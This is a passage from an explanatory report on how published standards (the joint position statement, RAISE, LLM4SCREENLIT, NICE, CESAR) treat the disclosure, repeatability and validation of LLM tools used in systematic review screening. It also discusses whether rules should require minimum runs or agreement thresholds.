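If a pilot shows that an open model finds as many eligible papers as a hosted one, the open model is the better choice for an auditable review because it can be rerun. If it finds fewer, as Qwen did in the statin review, being able to rerun it doesn't make up for the missed papers. The hosted model gives the review more of the evidence to start with, and a full log of its decisions still lets another team check every exclusion after the model shuts down.

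## What do the published standards require?

Whether a team has to publish its log or run its tool more than once depends on the journal or agency that will receive the review. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare practice) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four large producers of systematic reviews, share one policy. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. The four organisations also support the aims of the RAISE guidance.

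According to Thomas and Hair, RAISE began as a single paper in September 2024 and became three in summer 2025: recommendations for each role, a guide to building and evaluating tools, and a guide to choosing and using them. The group has since updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal. The joint position refers to version 2.1, which was still in development in September 2025, and recommends that reviewers follow the newest version.

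### Five points compared

The table compares four texts. The last is a scoring index for research on published reviews, not a rule for authors.

| Text | Model version | Prompts and settings | Seed | Repeated runs | Raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position, Flemyng and colleagues | "version(s) and date(s) used" | Publish inputs "wherever possible and practical" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Publish "wherever possible and practical" |
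| RAISE, as presented by Thomas and Hair | Version and date of use | Customisation, training and parameters | Not in the disclosure template | "Response stability" when evaluating an LLM tool, with no number | Data, code and materials when reporting an evaluation |
| LLM4SCREENLIT, Madeyski and colleagues | No separate item | Release prompts and code | Release seeds | "Quantify LLM output consistency", with no number | Full counts of right and wrong decisions, curated data |
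| Disclosure index, Jay and colleagues | Version number, release date or retrieval date | Report those used | Not mentioned | Not scored | Not mentioned |

Under the wording "wherever possible and practical", a team that published neither its prompts nor its outputs could argue that publishing them was impractical. The disclosure index is also lenient, because a team can satisfy the item on model version with a date alone. If a chatbot's website displays only a general model name, that date may be enough for the provider to identify the model but not for the reader to do so.

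Three reporting checklists from 2025 partly overlap. Holst and colleagues proposed PRISMA-trAIce as an addition to PRISMA for reviews that use AI, with items on the tool, its version, the prompts and how people worked with it. GAMER, by Luo and colleagues, is for any medical research that uses generative AI. Its nine items include the tool's specifications, the prompting techniques and how the authors verified the content. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, is for studies that develop or test LLMs in healthcare, so it suits an evaluation of a screening tool better than a review that uses one. It covers settings such as the seed and temperature, and the consistency of outputs.

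Jay and colleagues describe GAMER and PRISMA-trAIce as scholarly proposals. They hope their study will inform later AI extensions to PRISMA and to AMSTAR 2, the current AMSTAR quality checklist.

### Disclosing a tool and testing it

Suppose the melatonin team follows the joint position closely. It names the model and the dates, publishes the prompt and all 900 decisions, and cites an evaluation in which the model had high recall. Readers still can't tell whether a second run would have kept the same three trials.

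Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable". For now, the advice for every LLM-based tool is to "proceed with mitigations", which means that either a person verifies the outputs or the team validates the tool within its own review. Flemyng gave the reason in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*: "We don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out".

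Both mitigations deal with repeatability only indirectly. If a person checks every extracted number against the paper, it matters little that a second run might have returned a different one. But in screening, checking every rejection means screening all the records by hand, so a team that wants to save time will test the tool on a sample instead. A single run on that sample measures only how the tool performed in that run. When Fagerberg and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini their largest batches, recall varied so much that one validation run could easily have shown much higher recall than the main screening that followed.

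Flemyng also lists reasons to reject a tool, including "validation that is not replicable". This applies to the study that evaluated the tool, not to the tool's outputs, so a replicable evaluation can still show that the tool gives a different list each time.

Only a few sources mention measuring stability. Thomas and Hair list "response stability" among the points to consider when building or evaluating an LLM tool. The EPPI-Centre, the research group at University College London where Thomas works, asks in its slides on new LLM tools, "Are the results the same each time?"

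Madeyski and colleagues are the most direct about reporting consistency, but it is unclear how firmly they recommend it. They label it "optional" in their list of good practices, then include it among their recommendations without that label. They also think a detailed analysis, such as one that varies the temperature, may need a separate study.

The guidance on stability comes from the RAISE paper for people who build and evaluate tools. Cochrane's *Building and evaluating AI tools*, the page for a November 2026 webinar, describes the same concepts as also relevant to "review teams designing local prompts". If the melatonin team writes its own screening prompt, it is in effect building a tool.

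### Who has to comply?

The joint position applies to authors who publish with the four organisations, and the organisations' editors can enforce it. Authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally don't need to list tools that only improve spelling or grammar.

Whether a review must disclose its use of a tool depends on what counts as AI. Flemyng and colleagues include everything from rule-based automation to LLMs, which would cover the machine-learning features in Covidence. Jay and colleagues plan to treat Covidence as conventional software without AI. A review that used those features without disclosing them could therefore violate the joint position and still be classified as AI-free in Jay and colleagues' study.

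The four organisations call on tool builders to publish how a tool works, how they tested it and where it performs badly, but cannot make them do so. Cochrane has some influence as a customer. It favoured developers committed to its standards of rigour when it chose tools for the CESAR project. Flemyng adds that some developers have published missing information after Cochrane asked for it.

RAISE also calls for a separate assessment of each AI system within a platform. A good result for Elicit's screening, for example, would not justify using its data extraction.

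Madeyski and colleagues want journals to require researchers to report prompts, random seeds and complete counts of correct and incorrect decisions. These recommendations are binding only if a journal adopts them.

Health-technology agencies have more power, because companies submit evidence to them hoping for a favourable decision. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, published *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* in 2024. It says companies should use AI only where it has "demonstrable value" and should explain their reasons. NICE "requires" that any use of AI maintain transparency, rigour and trust in its guidance.

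NICE lists possible uses of AI, but its *How this position statement was developed* says that the list is not an endorsement and that organisations should discuss their plans with NICE. So a company that screened records with an LLM would have to defend that choice in its own submission. Canada's Drug Agency later took a similar position that drew on NICE's, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*.

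NICE's rules may soon become more specific. In February, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed the position statement as current guidance, but described planned updates based on in-house experiments, living reviews and outside consultation. NICE also intends to add best-practice principles from its work on generative AI. In the United States, the National Academies are updating their systematic review standards, and Thomas and Hair have proposed including RAISE's expectations on responsibility, rigour, reporting and human oversight.

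### How often do researchers report these details?

The evidence behind RAISE often lacks the details researchers need to judge repeatability. *Reproducibility, Auditability, and the Prompt Dependency Problem*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Dhas, Queen V and colleagues, examined the 30 evaluations of general-purpose LLMs that the RAISE papers cite.

| Feature of the evaluation | Evaluations, of 30 |
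|---|---|
| Compared the model with a human reference | 23 |
| Tested consistency across repeated runs | 10 |
| Shared code and data openly | 8 |
| Reported temperature or similar settings | 7 |

All six researchers work for MadeAi, an AI vendor with an interest in how people judge competing tools. Still, their finding agrees with that of Madeyski and colleagues, who found that only two of 29 papers on LLM screening examined consistency. The two samples may overlap, and the difference between ten and two could reflect different definitions as well as different papers.

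The joint position allows authors to justify using a tool by citing an evaluation of it, but 20 of the 30 evaluations that RAISE cites don't test repeated runs. Authors can therefore follow the rule by citing one of those 20 without learning whether the tool's results are repeatable.

The evaluations RAISE cites were done before it was published, so their figures describe earlier practice and aren't evidence that researchers are ignoring the standards. Measuring compliance would require comparing reviews written before and after the rules took effect.

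There is less evidence from published reviews. Most of the reviews that Bastounis and colleagues sampled used AI only for writing tasks, many of which the joint position would not require authors to declare. In some other reviews, Scotti and colleagues couldn't tell whether machine learning was switched on, which has to be known before anyone can check its version or settings.

### A study with five runs per screening task

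Jay and colleagues plan to collect at least 150 AI-assisted health reviews and 300 comparable reviews with no reported AI use. They will then turn 20 to 30 of these reviews into tasks for LLMs and people.

Each screening task contains 200 to 400 records, which each model will screen five times with the same prompt and, where possible, the same settings. This makes 20,000 to 60,000 decisions per model. The models will also repeat risk-of-bias ratings on 20 to 40 studies per review and data extraction on five to ten, but the protocol does not specify how many times. In another task, the models will summarise a fixed set of results, and the team will code each summary for the direction, size and certainty of the effect.

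The design fills several gaps. It includes ratings and written conclusions, which researchers have rerun less often than screening decisions. Two people will also do each task, so the team can compare agreement between models with agreement between people on the same material. The team also plans to compare low temperature with default settings on models that still let users set the temperature.

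The study's design will limit what its results can show. The team left out search strategies because they have no single right answer to compare against, so the study won't cover one of the least repeatable stages. Each screening task combines all the studies a review included with a limited number of other records, so eligible papers will be more common than in a real search, which tends to raise kappa. The prompts will ask for final decisions without written reasoning, but some current models reason before every answer whatever the prompt says.

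The team scheduled the repeated runs for May to October 2026 and expects to publish in mid-2027. By then, providers may have withdrawn some of the models it tested.

### Objections to the rules

The first complaint about the standards is that they are burdensome. Flemyng and colleagues accept that validating a tool takes time, effort and skill, and that a team may decide the gain isn't worth it. Repeated runs are a small part of that burden, since five runs on all 900 melatonin records would cost $72 at the price Hilkenmeier's team paid.

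The most time-consuming part of testing a tool is making the human screening decisions to compare it with. If 5% of records are eligible, finding the 29 eligible papers needed to rule out a recall below 90% means screening about 580 records by hand, which takes one person 10 to 14 hours. Most of that time isn't extra, because someone would have had to screen those records anyway. In a small review, though, the sample could include most of the records, leaving few for the tool to screen.

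The joint position lets authors save work by basing their case for a tool on an earlier, justified use of it in a review with a similar scope. This is reasonable if the prompt, model version and batch size are also the same. Otherwise, the earlier result may not apply to the new review.

Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. For example, LLM4SCREENLIT asks researchers to release their seeds, but OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting. RAISE has adopted frequent updates as one solution, but readers then need to know which version applied when the team wrote its protocol.

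It would be better to write rules about results than about settings. A team can report how often two runs agreed whatever controls the provider offers, and that figure will still make sense after the provider removes the temperature setting. A rule about settings could let authors state that the provider offers none.

The most serious objection is that a completed checklist can give false assurance. A team that reported a temperature of zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting, could still mark that item as complete. Jay and colleagues recognise that a review can also score well on AMSTAR 2 and PRISMA, the two established checklists they will use, and still contain wrong numbers. They will explore whether reviews that disclose more about AI also score higher on these checklists. A positive result would be weak evidence for disclosure rules, because careful teams may both disclose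 more and score higher.

Disclosure is usually defended as a way to let other people find errors. Readers can find errors in published outputs by comparing them with the original papers, but they can't do so from a statement that the team used a certain model with human oversight. The prompts and raw outputs are therefore the most useful items for finding errors, and the joint position makes their disclosure conditional on what is practical.

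### Should there be a minimum?

None of these standards sets a minimum number of runs or a minimum level of agreement between runs. Flemyng writes that the field has no agreed definition of "good enough" for an AI tool, and Cochrane has acknowledged that there is no consensus on how correct a review done by people alone should be. Jay and colleagues consider acceptable thresholds "beyond the scope" of their study.

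CESAR sets numerical limits only for deciding when to drop a tool from the study. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026, and Flemyng lists the limits. A tool is dropped if it crosses either limit in a row.

| Measure | Limit for the estimate | Limit for the upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: recall | Below 80% | Below 95% |
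| Full-text screening: ineligible papers rejected | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The second limit for recall is easier to meet with little data. A tool that found 17 of 20 eligible papers would be kept, because its interval extends to about 97%. A tool that found 170 of 200 would be dropped despite having the same 85% recall, because its interval ends at about 90%.

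The last row looks like a mistake. Flemyng explains that the second limit removes a tool if even the most optimistic estimate falls short. For errors, the most optimistic estimate is the lower end of the interval, but the row uses the upper end. Taken literally, the rule would remove a tool that made no major errors in 100 items, because the upper end would still be about 3.6%.

The study's only other limit is for ease of use, so none of its limits directly concerns repeatability. A recall limit does indirectly limit disagreement between runs. If two runs each find a share r of the eligible papers, they can disagree on at most 2(1 − r) of them, which is 10% at a recall of 95% and 40% at 80%. A strict recall limit could therefore make a separate limit for agreement unnecessary, but only if every run meets it, and a team that runs its tool once can't know that.

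Supporters of a minimum can also point to how researchers treat human reviewers. Jay and colleagues require their reviewers to agree on at least 80% of ten practice records before screening begins, but they set no such threshold for the models they are studying. A fixed number of runs would also make results easier to compare, since the chance that all runs agree falls as the number of runs rises.

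The case against an agreement threshold is stronger. Such a threshold would favour tools that make the same mistakes every time, as Qwen did in the statin review. Hilkenmeier and colleagues suggested a minimum for agreement between different models, but it would also have passed two datasets in which the models unanimously rejected many relevant records. Kappa and similar measures also depend on how many records are eligible, so one threshold would be harder to meet in some reviews than in others.

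Requiring a minimum number of runs has fewer drawbacks. No single number suits every purpose, but two is the fewest that can reveal variation. A rule could require teams to run the tool at least twice on the validation sample and publish, separately for eligible and ineligible records, how many the tool kept in both runs, in only one and in neither. This would take little extra time or money and wouldn't encourage teams to choose a stable but inaccurate tool.

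The team could then require each run to reach a minimum recall. Madeyski and colleagues recommend setting this minimum in advance for each review and returning the work to people if the tool falls short. They give the example of requiring the lower confidence limit for recall to be above 80%. Even a tool that finds every eligible paper can meet that requirement with 95% confidence only if the sample contains at least 14 eligible papers. The melatonin review has only three, so no tool could pass, and people would have to screen the records.
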